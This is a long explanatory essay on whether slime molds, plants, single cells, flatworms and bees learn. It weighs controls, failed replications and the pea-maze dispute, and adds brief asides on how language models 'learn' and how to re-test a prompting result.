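Vogel and Dussutour describe this as one individual transferring learned behavior to another. Reid objects that after fusion there is only one individual, whose contents have mixed. Separating the pair doesn't fully answer him, because each piece is a fragment of the mixed cell. Under either description, the experiment suggests that the change isn't fixed in one part of the trained slime mold.

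The researchers also argued that the trained slime mold's contents had not simply been diluted. They expected dilution to make the response rise in a straight line with the proportion of trained members, but it rose until about 40% of members were trained and then leveled off. However, a diluted substance would produce the same curve if its effect stopped increasing above a certain concentration.

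### Salt inside the cell

Boussard, Delescluse and colleagues (2019), in *Memory inception and preservation in slime moulds*, identified the salt itself as a likely candidate for that substance. They fed slime molds salted oat gel for six days and then tested them on salty bridges. The trained slime molds contained about ten times as much sodium as untrained ones, and those with the most sodium avoided salt the least. The trained slime molds expelled most of the sodium within three days of returning to plain food, and earlier work had found that avoidance also returns within two or three days.

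The researchers then dried some slime molds until they became dormant, and revived them a month later. Within a day, 94 of 100 trained slime molds crossed a salty bridge, compared with 54 of 98 untrained ones. The trained ones had kept some of their extra sodium throughout.

In the most direct test, the researchers placed a drop of salt water or pure water on untrained slime molds, waited two hours for them to absorb it, and moved them to a salty dish. Both groups took about equally long to set out, but those that had absorbed salt then spread faster, so absorbing salt reproduced part of the effect of training.

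Boisseau and colleagues swapped in a second repellent, but neither salt study did. So the evidence that the change is specific to one repellent comes from experiments with quinine and caffeine, while the evidence about its cause comes from experiments with salt. Boussard and colleagues suggest that *Physarum* may also absorb quinine and caffeine, but they did not measure this.

### An increase in avoidance

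Smith-Ferguson, Burnham and Beekman (2021), in *Experience shapes future foraging decisions in a brainless organism*, got the opposite result with salt. They gave slime molds repeated choices in which the better food came with exposure to light, salt or lavender. Over time the slime molds became more willing to feed in the light and less willing to feed where there was salt. Lavender had no effect. The researchers kept only individuals that always accepted the risk or always avoided it. Such selection can create a false trend, but it probably doesn't explain this one alone, because the trend ran the same way in both groups.

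According to Reid, the researchers suggest that their slime molds accumulated more salt than those of Boussard and colleagues, which had one long exposure rather than repeated ones. That would not explain why Vogel and Dussutour's slime molds, which were exposed to salt once a day, avoided it less and less. Measuring sodium under both procedures would show whether the amount absorbed accounts for the difference.

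The conflict also shows how loosely researchers can apply the word "learning". A decrease in avoidance can count as habituation and an increase as sensitization, so almost any change will qualify unless they predict the direction beforehand. An increase might instead mean that the salt injured the slime molds. Anyone claiming sensitization should at least show that the exposed slime molds still move and feed normally on plain agar.

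### Whether absorbed salt is a memory

The slime mold may only have become tolerant of salt, in which case its change in behavior isn't memory. Salt outside a cell draws water out of it, and extra salt inside reduces that water loss. A cucumber that has sat in brine loses less water in a second jar of brine, without remembering the first. Sodium also slows *Physarum* by changing the voltage across its membrane, and Boussard and colleagues suggest that sodium inside the cell might restore that voltage. On either account, a trained slime mold responds less because the salt affects it less, not because it ignores the salt.

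Survival after a longer dormancy fits this interpretation. When the team revived slime molds after a year, 224 of 267 untrained ones died, compared with about half of the trained ones. In Quanta Magazine's *Slime Molds Remember — but Do They Learn?*, the neuroscientist John Smythies said this was not evidence of learning, because "'Learning' implies behavior and dying is not that!"

Brains also store memories through physical and chemical changes, so identifying sodium as the chemical involved doesn't by itself rule out memory in slime molds. Reid defines memory as the means of storing and retrieving information, and the sodium arguably fits. Its level depends on what the slime mold met in the past, some of it lasts through dormancy, and it changes how the slime mold responds when it meets salt again. Boussard and colleagues call it a "circulating memory" and suggest that keeping the salt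 could be useful, since a slime mold may wake from dormancy in the same salty place.

Some evidence also suggests that the absorbed repellent doesn't fully explain the habituation. *Relation between learning process and morphology of transport tube network* (2023) repeated the quinine training and found that the slime molds' tubes changed from a branching tree to a mesh over several days. If stored quinine were the only cause, disrupting the mesh should leave the habituation intact. The paper argues from experiments of this kind that stored quinine can't be the whole memory, but this follows only if disrupting the tubes doesn't change a slime mold's speed for other reasons.

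Nishi and colleagues reproduced the quinine results with a mathematical model that contains no stored quinine. It treats the slime mold as a front and a rear, each with its own fluid pressure, and sets the speed of the advancing tip as

speed = γ × (rear pressure − front pressure),

where γ is a constant that depends on the tubes. Pressure depends on a chemical that controls how strongly the body contracts. Quinine changes the amount of this chemical at the front, and the change reaches the rear by diffusion. Whatever remains at the end of one day is the starting point for the next, so earlier crossings affect later ones. The model's typical error in crossing time was about 0.9 hours. But its equations represent the repellent with a single on-off switch, so they can't explain why a slime mold accustomed to quinine still avoids caffeine.

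Both sides can agree that past exposure changed the cell and its later behavior. It is still unclear whether a trained slime mold responds less to a threat it still detects, or whether the salt now threatens it less. A test for dishabituation would help, because if a novel stimulus brought back avoidance while the sodium stayed high, tolerance could not be the full explanation. Without such a test, "habituation" describes the quinine results better than the salt results.

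### Anticipating the cold

Saigusa and colleagues (2008), whose experiment Reid describes, exposed *Physarum* to short spells of cold, dry air at regular intervals, such as once an hour. Cold is not a substance, so a cell cannot store it. The slime molds slowed down each time. After three spells the researchers left out the fourth, and the slime molds slowed down anyway at about the time it was due. When no more cold came, they returned to steady movement. Six hours later, a single cold spell restarted the anticipatory slowing.

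Fatigue is a poor explanation for a response that occurs on schedule without a stimulus. A better rival explanation is that the regular cold spells set off a rhythm inside the cell that continues for a while after they stop. Reid points out that rats time intervals with a self-sustaining internal rhythm and that *Physarum* might use its pulsing in the same way, though nobody had tested this when he wrote. The revival after six hours is harder to explain with a single leftover rhythm, but it might occur if the cell contained many rhythms that had drifted out of step and the new cold spell brought them back together.

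The anticipation would still be real with a mechanism like that, since the mechanism would carry information about the interval forward in time. The most useful control would be a second group given the same number of cold spells at irregular times. If those slime molds also slowed down an hour after the last cold spell, the slowing would not come from a stored interval.

### *Mimosa* and the falling pot

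Researchers reported habituation in *Mimosa* over a century ago. Farkas and Dobránszki (2024) write in *Vegetal memory through the lens of transcriptomic changes* that Pfeffer described a change in the plant's sensitivity to repeated touch, and that Bose found that plants accustomed to falling water drops still responded to a finger. In 2014, Gagliano and colleagues repeatedly dropped potted *Mimosa* plants a short distance. The plants folded their leaves at first but then stopped, and they still kept their leaves open when tested again 28 days later.

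*Mimosa* would benefit from ignoring a harmless disturbance. *Habituation as optimal filtering* (2024) notes that folded leaves interfere with photosynthesis, and that the plant reopens its leaves during rain even though drops keep striking them. But the benefit doesn't show that learning produced the change in behavior.

Gagliano's team tested for fatigue by shaking plants that no longer responded to the drop. The plants folded their leaves, so the leaves could still move. But a shake may be a stronger stimulus than a short fall, and tired leaves might respond only to the stronger one. Folding after a shake also isn't dishabituation, which would require the plants to start responding to the drop again. The change in behavior was still present after four weeks, which is better evidence against fatigue because the leaves should have had time to recover. It doesn't rule out a lasting change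 in the leaves themselves, such as damage.

Bose's comparison has the same weakness, because a finger may press harder than a drop of water. Experimenters can address this by training one group on each of two stimuli and then testing each group on the other stimulus, as Boisseau and colleagues did with slime molds. If caffeine had simply been the stronger repellent, slime molds trained on quinine would have avoided it, but those trained on caffeine would not have avoided quinine.

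Reed-Guy and colleagues touched *Mimosa* leaves repeatedly in 2017 and found that in some cases closure time rose over the trials, which suggests sensitization. Farkas and Dobránszki do not think this contradicts Gagliano's result, because the two teams used stimuli that differed in kind, number and duration. They may be right, but the two studies don't show which treatments make *Mimosa* respond less and which make it respond more.

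### Conditioning single cells

Tests of associative learning need a further control. An animal that begins to flinch at a light after repeated pairings with a shock may have learned that the light predicts the shock, or the shocks may have made it flinch at everything. Experimenters check by giving a second group the same lights and shocks at separate times, which is called a pseudoconditioning control. If both groups change equally, the pairing made no difference.

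Beatrice Gelber's experiments on *Paramecium*, which eats bacteria, are the best-known attempt to condition a single cell. *Reconsidering the evidence for learning in single cells* (Gershman, Balbi and colleagues, 2021) describes how she repeatedly dipped a wire into the culture, coating it with bacteria every third time. She then dipped in a clean wire and counted the cells that clung to it. More cells clung than before training, and more than in an untrained group. A third group, exposed only to clean wires, showed no increase.

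Critics replied that the bacteria themselves could have changed the cells' behavior. Another psychologist, Donald Jensen, proposed that bacteria make *Paramecium* more inclined to attach to surfaces, perhaps by releasing carbon dioxide or other substances. Gelber's early comparison groups can't rule this out, because neither received bacteria. A pseudoconditioned group would have received the same bacteria when no wire was in the water.

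Gershman and colleagues think critics dismissed Gelber too quickly. They point out that her trained cells did not approach the wire in the dark, which suggests that the cells used light to detect it rather than just following chemicals from leftover bacteria. The cells also retained the effect for three hours when Gelber spaced out the training trials but not when she crowded them together, a pattern also seen in animals from bees to humans. These findings make her claim worth testing again, but they don't replace the missing comparison.

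Another early experiment shows why such comparisons matter. *Paramecium* cells in a narrow vertical tube got faster at escaping by swimming down, apparently because they associated that movement with relief. When later researchers put *Stentor* cells in a similar tube, the cells swam downward more often even when the exit was at the top and swimming down did not let them escape.

The largest recent claim concerns amoebas, which normally crawl toward the negative electrode in an electric field. Carrasco-Pujante, Bringas and colleagues (2021), in *Associative Conditioning Is a Robust Systemic Behavior in Unicellular Organisms*, studied more than 2,000 cells of three species. During training, they switched on the field and placed an attractive chemical at the positive electrode. They then tested cells with the field alone. They report that 78% of the conditioned cells went to the positive electrode,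 and that the new behavior lasted about 40 minutes on average.

The researchers rested the cells in a separate dish for ten minutes before testing, so the cells were probably not simply continuing in the direction they had been going. They also ran a short test before training, because some populations went to the positive electrode without any training. But they tested only cells that had moved to that electrode during training. The 78% therefore doesn't measure what share of all cells exposed to the pairing would have changed, and the selected cells may have been unusual from the start. A fair comparison group would be cells selected the same way after exposure to the field and the chemical separately.

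### Flatworms that failed the test

Planarians are flatworms with brains of 10,000 to 12,000 neurons. From the 1950s onward, several laboratories reported teaching them to contract in response to a light that came before an electric shock. One review counted 36 successes and seven published failures. Some researchers claimed that planarians could acquire memories by eating trained worms.

Kelso, Snyder and Gershman (2026), in *Failure to classically condition G. dorotocephala and S. mediterranea flatworms*, repeated a 1960s procedure, chosen because it included a pseudoconditioning control. Twelve worms received 125 trials in which a three-second light ended with a one-second shock, and twelve others received lights and shocks separately. The number of responses fell by 0.02 per block of trials, whereas it had risen by about 1.4 per block in the original study, and the two groups did not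 differ significantly. The researchers also tried a recent procedure with a longer light, several pairings that used ultraviolet light, a second species, and worms from a Michigan river where the original experimenter may have collected his. None of these produced evidence of conditioning.

They also found a problem with counting responses by eye. Two people who scored the same trials agreed on 92% of them, but mostly because both had seen nothing happen. On trials where at least one saw a contraction, they agreed only 22% of the time. Several of the older studies reported good agreement between observers, but in many cases the footage is lost or unavailable. Computer analysis found no sign of learning in the new experiments either.

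Kelso and colleagues conclude that these procedures failed to condition these species, not that planarians can't learn, and they admit that they can't explain the earlier successes. Their caution makes sense, because failed replications can also mislead. Gershman and colleagues recount how a failed replication discredited Herbert Spencer Jennings's early observations of *Stentor* for decades, although the replication had used a different species. More recent experiments with the right species supported his observations.

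If a plant had produced the same results as the planarian flatworms, many people would have taken that as evidence that plants can't learn. Planarians get more benefit of the doubt because they have brains, and because a roundworm with only 302 neurons can learn to avoid things. Those are reasons to expect planarians can learn, but they don't change what the failed experiment shows. If one failed procedure isn't enough to show that planarians can't learn, it isn't enough to show that pea seedlings can't.

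### Three ways a language model can "learn"

When someone says that a language model learned something, they may mean any of three changes. Developers may have changed its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and so altered its behavior in every later conversation. A user may have put information in the prompt, the text the model receives before it answers. After reading five examples in an invented code, a model may translate a sixth, but its weights stay the same, and it can lose the ability in a new conversation without the examples. Or the product may have saved a note in a memory file and added it to later prompts, a change that outlasts the conversation but disappears if someone deletes the file.

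Gershman and colleagues define learning broadly, as a persistent and adaptive change in behavior caused by experience. In an AI system, a useful change to the weights meets this definition most easily. Information in the prompt affects behavior only while it remains there, so it is doubtful whether the change is persistent. A change that depends on a memory file qualifies if the file counts as part of the system. The same question arises for the slime mold *Physarum*, which avoids places where it has left slime. Farkas and Dobránszki classify that slime as external memory.

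An evaluator can tell which change occurred by asking the question again in two new conversations, one with the memory file and one without. They also need a control like the one for pseudoconditioning, because a model may do better on a second attempt by chance or because the extra text made the task clearer. With the invented code, they could show the model the same five examples with the translations shuffled. If it translated the sixth just as well, it had not learned the code from the examples.

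## Repeating a surprising result in pea plants

Even a well-controlled experiment can mislead, because luck or some peculiarity of one laboratory may have produced the result. The usual remedy is for someone else to repeat the experiment. Researchers had tried to condition plants since the 1960s, mostly using *Mimosa*. According to *Debunking a myth*, a review of that work found a mixture of positive and negative results, and nobody had replicated the positive ones. In 2016 came a much stronger claim of conditioning, in garden peas. The only published attempt to repeat that experiment failed, but the peas in the second laboratory also responded differently to light, which makes the failure hard to interpret.

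### Training peas with a fan and a light

Gagliano, Vyazovskiy and colleagues (2016), in *Learning by Association in Plants*, adapted Pavlov's procedure to pea seedlings. Because the seedlings grow toward blue light, that light replaced the dogs' food, and the wind from a small fan replaced the sound. Each seedling grew in the dark inside its own Y-shaped plastic pipe. After three days of training it was about a centimeter below the fork, and on the fourth day it had to grow into one arm or the other.

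In each of three daily training sessions, the fan blew for 90 minutes. The light came on an hour after the fan started and stayed on for an hour, so the two overlapped for half an hour. For one group, the fan and light were always in the same arm, so the wind came from the side where the light would appear. For another group, they were always in opposite arms, so the light would appear on the side away from the wind. The researchers kept moving the equipment between the arms so that neither left nor right was reliably the bright side.

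On the fourth day there was no light. Twenty-six seedlings got the fan alone, placed so that a seedling that had learned from its training would grow away from the last light. The fan blew in the arm opposite the last light for seedlings trained with the fan and light together, and in the same arm as the last light for those trained with them apart. A seedling might simply keep growing toward the last light, so one that had learned would have to overcome that tendency. The other 19 seedlings, the controls, had the same training but spent the fourth day undisturbed in the dark.

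All 19 controls grew into the arm where the light had last been. Among the seedlings that got the fan, 8 of the 13 trained with the fan and light in the same arm grew into the other arm, as did 9 of the 13 trained with them in different arms. In a second experiment, which paired the fan and light only in the same arm, 11 of 18 seedlings followed the fan, and all 10 controls grew toward where the light had last been. Gagliano and colleagues called this the "first unequivocal evidence" of associative learning in plants.

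In the second experiment, the researchers also shifted the daily rhythm of some seedlings so that training and testing fell partly or wholly in the plants' night. Only 47% and 20% of the seedlings in these two groups followed the fan. The researchers concluded that peas learn best at the time of day when they would normally get light. But only 46% and 70% of the controls in these groups grew toward the last light, so even in the original laboratory, the controls behaved uniformly only under some conditions.

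### How much the result depends on the controls

Gagliano and colleagues used Fisher's exact test to compare the seedlings that got the fan with the controls. The test gives the probability, called the p-value, that chance alone would divide the plants at least that unevenly. By convention, scientists call a result significant if the p-value is below 0.05.

The published figure is easy to check. The comparison for seedlings trained with the fan and light together involved 23 plants, 13 with the fan and 10 controls. Eight of the 23 grew away from the last light, and all eight had the fan. If the fan made no difference, those eight could have been any eight of the 23. There are 490,314 ways to choose eight plants from 23, and 1,287 of them include only plants with the fan. The test also counts equally improbable splits in the opposite direction, which here means the 45 ways of choosing only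 controls. The p-value is therefore

p = (1,287 + 45) / 490,314 ≈ 0.0027,

which matches the paper. It is this small mainly because the controls were perfectly uniform. If the seedlings with the fan had done exactly the same but some controls had also strayed from the last light, the p-value would have risen quickly:

| Controls growing away from the last light | p-value |
|---|---|
| 0 of 10 (observed) | 0.0027 |
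| 1 of 10 | 0.029 |
| 2 of 10 | 0.090 |
| 3 of 10 | 0.21 |
| 4 of 10 | 0.41 |

If two controls had grown the other way, the result would not have been significant. But the controls' uniformity was probably not luck. Counting the normal-daytime group in the second experiment, all 29 controls grew toward where the light had last been. Even if each had a 90% chance of doing so, all 29 would do it only about 5% of the time.

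A difference from the controls shows that the fan affected growth, but not that the plants had learned what it signaled. The fan might have disrupted their growth toward where the light had last been, so that they grew into an arm at random. Across the three groups, 28 of 44 seedlings grew into the arm expected if they had learned. A fair coin would give a split at least that uneven about 10% of the time, so these results alone are weak evidence that the growth wasn't random.

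In a preliminary test, the researchers put lights in both arms and the fan in one, and found that the fan did not affect which way 30 seedlings grew. That makes a strong attraction or aversion to wind unlikely. But because both arms were lit, the test could not show whether the fan would disrupt a seedling's tendency to grow in one particular direction. A better control would be a pseudoconditioning group, trained with wind and light at unrelated times. The Discover magazine article *Garden Greenery is Brainier Than You Think* describes a control group for which the fan and light were unrelated, but the published experiment had no such group.

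The same article quotes Gagliano as saying that she had expected peas to choose arms at random, as experimenters assume animals do in a maze. Discover reports that she thought the experiment had failed and was about to dismantle it when she saw what the plants were doing. Peas that always grow toward the last light need a different baseline from animals that wander. But when researchers choose a baseline after seeing the results, the p-value is less convincing until new plants show the same result. The second experiment helps, though it came from the same laboratory.

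### Markel's repetition

In *Lack of evidence for associative learning in pea plants*, Markel (2020) followed the same training schedule with more plants and stricter scoring. In the original experiment, one researcher called out each plant's number and the arm it had grown into, while the researcher who had set up the test wrote them down. Markel removed the fans and lights, put the mazes in random order and left the room. An observer who had no other role then scored the plants, counting only those that had grown more than 5 millimeters into one arm and not at all into the other.

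Neither comparison came close to significance:

| Training | Gagliano and colleagues: plants with fan, controls | p-value | Markel: plants with fan, controls | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fan and light together | 13, 10 | 0.0027 | 61, 60 | 0.335 |
| Fan and light apart | 13, 9 | 0.0017 | 42, 40 | 0.387 |

Markel excluded about 40% of the plants, mostly because they had reached the fork before the test day or had not entered an arm by the end of it. The exclusions were nearly equal across groups, which matters because uneven exclusions on that scale can distort a result. Of the 95 plants in each of the two larger groups, 61 and 60 remained. The 2016 paper does not mention any exclusions, so readers can't tell whether every seedling reached the fork on time or the researchers left some out.

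The most important difference was in the controls, which in Markel's experiment grew toward the last light only slightly more often than away from it. Another 27 seedlings got the moving light but never a fan, and their split did not differ significantly from even.

### Stray light and other explanations

In *Comment on 'Lack of evidence for associative learning in pea plants'* (2020), Gagliano, Vyazovskiy and colleagues replied that Markel's protocol was unsuitable for testing associative learning. They argued that Pavlov's dogs salivated at food every time, but Markel's peas did not reliably grow toward the light, so the fan had no dependable response to trigger. They suspected that stray light was the cause. Their own mazes had stood about 20 centimeters apart in a dark room, while Markel's were crowded into a small growth cabinet where light could leak between them or reflect off the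 walls.

Markel (2020), in *Response to comment on 'Lack of evidence for associative learning'*, conceded that unreliable growth toward the light made learning harder to detect, and that the closer spacing of the mazes let in more background light. But most of the apparent difference in brightness between the two experiments disappeared when Markel adjusted the images for differences between the cameras. The light inside each maze was also much stronger than any light from neighboring mazes, and the background light was present only while all the maze lights were on.

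Markel also argued that the surprising result came from the original controls. Most experiments on growth toward light use at least three hours of light from one side. In seedlings of *Arabidopsis*, a small plant common in laboratories, bending has barely begun after one hour. The peas got only one hour of light at a time, mostly from above, and earlier sessions had lit them from the other side. Growing shoots also move in slow circles, so a slight bend was less likely to determine which arm a pea entered many hours later.

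Markel's study lacked a simple control that might have narrowed the disagreement, a test of whether the peas would grow toward a light that never moved. In a preliminary test by Gagliano's team, all 10 seedlings had done so. Markel explained in the peer-review correspondence that problems with the new equipment had made the data from a similar preliminary test untrustworthy, and admitted that the published study should have included such a test. If Markel's peas had also failed to grow toward a fixed light, the fault would probably lie in the equipment or the plants. If they had grown toward it, researchers could have focused on the moving light.

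The two experiments also differed in pea variety and lighting. Markel used a different variety because the original was not available in the United States, and argued that close relatives were unlikely to differ in something as complex as associative learning. That is reasonable, but they could still differ in how strongly they respond to light. Cvrčková and Konrádová (2021), in *Associative learning in plants*, note that a single mutation can change how tomatoes react to continuous light. They add that before training, Gagliano's seedlings grew under white fluorescent lamps and Markel's under red and blue LEDs, which lack some of the wavelengths that plants detect. But they do not think this difference rescues the claim, and suggest that if peas learn only after growing under the right lamp, the biological relevance of the learning is doubtful.

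A laboratory with some sympathy for plant cognition also had trouble repeating the pea experiment. Aditya Ponkshe and colleagues, including Paco Calvo, who directs MINT Lab at the University of Murcia, describe eleven problems they met, from germinating and transplanting the seedlings to designing the apparatus. The lab summarizes their paper on its project page, *A case study of learning in plants*. There it goes further and argues that opaque mazes make it impossible to accept or reject learning, because nobody can see how a plant behaved before it entered an arm. The group planned another replication with seeds and methods from Gagliano, time-lapse photography, and a preregistered analysis plan. FORRT's replication database, in its entry *Learning by Association in Plants*, still lists only one attempt, Markel's, and records it as failed.

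### What a failure shows when the controls also change

An experimenter can't use a dog that doesn't salivate at food to test whether dogs learn to salivate at a sound. Similarly, Markel's peas responded unreliably to light, so their failure to show learning is weak evidence that peas cannot learn. It is still some evidence, because the larger groups made up for some of the lost sensitivity. Suppose 40% of the controls had grown away from the light's last position, and 62% of the seedlings with the fan had done so, as in the original experiment. With about 60 plants in each group, Markel would have had a somewhat better than even chance of finding a significant difference. But that calculation assumes that an unreliable response to light wouldn't impair learning, which Gagliano's team denies.

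Markel's result is stronger evidence against the claim that peas trained this way always grow toward the last light. The 2016 p-values depend on that claim, and the published instructions were not enough to reproduce the behavior. In one laboratory, all 29 controls grew toward the last light, while in the other the controls split nearly evenly. That difference is too large to be chance, so something differed in the plants, lights, exclusions or scoring. Until someone finds out what, the original result is unconfirmed, though Markel has not refuted it.

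The next experiment could train a few dozen seedlings of the original variety with the moving light but no fan, and score them blind. If nearly all of them grew toward the light's last position, it would be worth adding the fan and a pseudoconditioning group. If they split evenly, there would be no sign of the contrast that produced the original p-values.

### Later claims about *Mimosa* and tomatoes

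Researchers have since reported other forms of learning in plants. *Mimosa*, which may habituate to being dropped, also folds and moves its leaves in a daily rhythm. In *Can Mimosa pudica Plants Enumerate Light Exposure Events?*, Vishton and Bartosh (2025) tested whether it could track how many periods of light it had received. They kept 18 cups of plants in one dark tent and repeated a three-day cycle, with 12 hours of light on each of the first two days and none on the third. A camera took a picture every 20 seconds, and they measured movement by the amount of change between pictures.

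The researchers compared the hours from midnight to 6 a.m., when the tent was always dark. At first the plants moved slightly more before the dark day than before the light days. After about 15 days they moved more before the light days, as if they had come to expect the light. To separate counting from timing, the researchers then shortened the "day" to 20 hours, and later chose a new length at random for each cycle. They report that the pattern carried over immediately to 20-hour days and also appeared with random lengths between 12 and 24 hours.

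Most of this evidence has weaknesses. The average movement on 20-hour days fit the pattern, but the difference between light and dark days in the hours before the lights were due was not significant (p = 0.415). The researchers acknowledge that they identified the limits of 12 and 24 hours only after looking at the data. They also analyzed all the plants as one group, so the study followed a single tent through many cycles, and a few plants could have produced the whole effect.

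The experiment had no second tent for comparison. Vishton and Bartosh argue that if two days of light simply affected the plants, the pattern would have appeared from the start, not after two weeks. But the plants were also growing and aging during those weeks. A second tent of plants of the same age, lit on an irregular schedule, would show whether the regular cycle mattered. Even then, the plants might respond to the total amount of light rather than the number of periods, since two periods deliver more light than one. Replacing the two periods with a single long one in some cycles would show whether amount or number mattered. The researchers say they have not conclusively demonstrated counting, and ask for replication with more controls.

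Farkas, Király and colleagues (2025), in *Short-term transcriptional memory and association-forming ability of tomato plants*, looked for association in gene activity instead of movement. They exposed tomato plants to five minutes of ultrasound and immediately watered them with a solution that mimics drought. Five days later, some of these plants got only ultrasound and others only the drought solution. The researchers had chosen four genes, two that responded to drought and two to ultrasound. They report that in three of the four, either stimulus alone now produced the response previously seen with the other. When they waited ten days instead of five, they found no association.

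The obvious rival explanation is that one stress makes a plant more reactive to any later stress. Farkas and colleagues tried to rule this out by choosing genes that normally respond to only one of the two stimuli. But those normal responses were in plants that had not been stressed before, and a recently stressed plant may react differently. The experiment's design included plants that got drought first and ultrasound five days later, without any pairing. If ultrasound also changed the activity of the drought genes in those plants, pairing would not be the cause, but the chart of the association results omits those plants.

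The researchers also measured only three plants per treatment at each point. For two of the genes, their case rests partly on finding no significant difference between the responses to ultrasound and to drought, but with so few plants, a test can miss even a sizeable difference. They describe their findings as confirming the pea study, but they used a different species, different stimuli and a different measure, so their results can't show whether peas follow a fan.

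### Repeating a test on an AI system

Suppose a researcher reports that a language model solves 60% of logic puzzles when prompted to draw a diagram first, and 50% without that instruction. A second team repeats the test six months later, and the model solves 95% with or without the instruction. The second team is in much the same position as Markel. The control result did not recur, and the model now has almost no room to improve, so the test provides little evidence about whether the instruction helped the original model.

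The most likely cause is that the model changed. A company can update a model without changing the name that users see, so the researcher should record the exact version, the settings and the full text of every prompt. If the developer has released the weights, the second team can test an identical copy, which nobody could do with Gagliano's peas. Before comparing results, the team should check that the model still solves about half the puzzles without the instruction. The team should also try an irrelevant instruction of similar length, in case any extra text changes the score.

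If people grade the answers, they should not know which prompt produced them. A diagram on the page would reveal the prompt, much as a fan left on a maze would have revealed the plant's treatment, so someone should remove the diagrams and shuffle the answers first. The team also needs to set a rule beforehand for incomplete answers and refusals, and it should report how many it excluded under each prompt.

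An improvement from 50% to 60% takes many trials to detect. With separate puzzles for each prompt, the team would need nearly 400 puzzles per prompt for an 80% chance of a significant result. Giving the model the same 13 puzzles thirty times each would produce as many answers, but they would mostly show how it handles those 13.

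## Finding which feature bees use when they seem to count

Unlike the pea result, bees' success at number tests is easy to repeat. Two teams have trained honeybees on the same set of printed cards, and both found that the bees learned to choose the card with more shapes, or the card with fewer, depending on which led to sugar water. The teams disagree about which feature of the cards the bees used. Cards with more shapes usually differ in other ways too, such as the total length of the shapes' outlines, and a bee could choose correctly by using one of those differences instead of number.

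### Ranking a blank card below one shape

In *Numerical ordering of zero in honey bees*, Howard, Avarguès-Weber and colleagues (2018) trained bees using white cards with one to six black shapes. Smithsonian Magazine reports that there were two groups of ten bees. Some bees got sugar water for choosing the larger number and others for choosing the smaller, and all were given bitter quinine for a wrong choice. The researchers then offered a blank card beside a card with one shape, with no reward for either. Science News' *Bees join an exclusive crew of animals* reports that bees trained to choose the smaller number went to the blank card 63% of the time. Random choice would give 50%.

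Howard distinguishes noticing that something is absent from ranking that absence as the lowest quantity. Before the bees, only some primates and an African grey parrot had passed tests of the second ability. The paper compared the bees' understanding with that of preschool children. The French research agency CNRS, where one of the team worked, went further in *Bees and the thought of naught* (2018), announcing that honeybees can "conceive and interpret zero".

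The bees' choice of the blank card seems to rule out the simplest explanation, that they had memorized pictures that led to sugar. But the blank card also has no outline or pattern, so a bee that had learned to prefer cards with less of either would choose it without representing zero or any other number.

### Cues that change with number

A continuous cue is a feature, such as edge length or area, that tends to increase with the number of items, so bees could use it instead of number. Howard's team had controlled one such cue by giving every card with shapes the same total black area. MaBouDi, Barron and colleagues (2021), in *Non-numerical strategies used by bees to solve numerical cognition tasks*, measured the other cues on the same cards and found that most increased with the number of shapes.

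It is hard to avoid this. Suppose a card has *n* equal squares with a total area of *A*. Each square has an area of *A*/*n*, so its side is √(*A*/*n*), and the total edge length of all the squares is

4*n* × √(*A*/*n*) = 4√(*nA*).

Four squares have twice as much edge as one square with the same total area. If the experimenter shrinks the four squares until the total edge length is the same on both cards, they have only a quarter of the single square's area. A bee could then find the larger number by choosing the card with less black. Using thin or irregular shapes on some cards can break the link between number and edge length or area, but each change may link number to some other feature.

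MaBouDi and colleagues used a rank correlation to report how closely each cue followed number. The correlation is 1 if the cue always rises with number and 0 if the two are unrelated.

| Cue | What it measures | Correlation with number on the 2018 cards |
|---|---|---|
| Area | Total amount of black | None: held constant |
| Edge length | Total length of the shapes' outlines | 0.93 |
| Spatial frequency | How much the card alternates between dark and light | 0.92 |
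| Convex hull | Size of the smallest region without dents that encloses all the shapes | 0.44 |

A picket fence has a higher spatial frequency than a wall with one wide door, because it switches between light and dark more often over the same distance. The researchers modeled this cue because they found no recent number study that had controlled for it. They also mention overall shape, which doesn't rise with number but could still let a bee choose correctly without counting. Three dots suggest a triangle and four suggest a square, so a bee might learn the figure without registering how many dots form it.

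### Setting number against the other cues

During training, number and the continuous cues all indicate the same card, so a bee's success doesn't show which it learned. Experimenters can separate them with a cue-conflict test, in which two possible explanations of the bee's success predict opposite choices.

MaBouDi and colleagues trained ten honeybees to choose cards with more shapes and ten to choose cards with fewer. Each card showed one to four squares, diamonds or circles. Each bee trained until it made eight correct choices out of ten, which took 41 choices on average. It then took three tests in which every card offered only water. The first test used a shape the bee had not seen in training, and 71.3% of choices were correct.

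In the second test, every card had two shapes, so a bee using only number should have had no preference. But one pair of cards had more edge length, a larger convex hull and higher spatial frequency than the other. Bees trained on "more" favored that pair, and bees trained on "fewer" favored the other. Only 32.5% of choices went against these continuous cues.

In the third test, the cue-conflict test, cards with two shapes had higher levels of all three continuous cues than cards with three shapes. Bees trained on "more" now mostly chose two shapes over three, and bees trained on "fewer" mostly chose three over two.

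| Test | Prediction if bees use number | Choices that fitted number | Choices that fitted the continuous cues |
|---|---|---|---|
| New shapes, all cues agree | Above 50% correct | 71.3% | 71.3% |
| Equal number, other cues differ | No preference | Not applicable | 67.5% |
| Number opposes the other cues | Above 50% for the number rule | 36.7% | 63.3% |

A natural liking for certain cards can't explain this, because the two groups of bees preferred opposite cards. Number also seems to have had little influence on their choices. If the bees had weighed number alongside the continuous cues, their preference should have weakened considerably when number conflicted with those cues. But the share of choices that fitted the continuous cues fell by only about four percentage points between the second test and the third, which is not much more than the uncertainty in either figure.

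The second test alone would have been less convincing. *An insect brain organizes numbers on a left-to-right mental number line* reports that bees that have learned to choose more items tend to choose larger items when the number is equal, which suggests that they have a single sense of "more" for number and size. So the bees in the second test might have learned a rule about number and applied it to another kind of "more" when they couldn't use number. That can't explain the third test, where they could have used number and mostly chose against it.

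All three continuous cues varied together, so the bees may have used any one of them or a combination. The tests also measured what the bees learned from this training, not what they are able to learn. MaBouDi and colleagues say they are not denying a sense of number to any animal. They cite a study in which adults compared groups of dots on displays designed so that number had little or no correlation with the continuous cues. Those cues still accounted for half of the variation in the adults' performance, even though adults can count. A bee's use of edge length therefore can't by itself show that bees lack a sense of number.

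*Quantitative abilities of invertebrates* (Gatto, Loukola and Agrillo, 2021) describes an experiment that offered untrained honeybees artificial flowers in 13 pairs of quantities. The bees preferred the larger quantity only when the smaller was a single flower. If bees don't readily attend to number, they may learn to use it only when training makes every easier cue useless.

### A model with nine neurons

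MaBouDi and colleagues also asked how simple a mechanism could pass the 2018 tests. They built a computer model with seven sensory neurons, one decision neuron and one neuron that signals reward or punishment. The model's only input is the spatial frequency of a card.

Each sensory neuron has a preferred spatial frequency, from zero to six on the model's scale, and fires more slowly the further a card is from it. Apart from some random noise, its firing rate in spikes per second is

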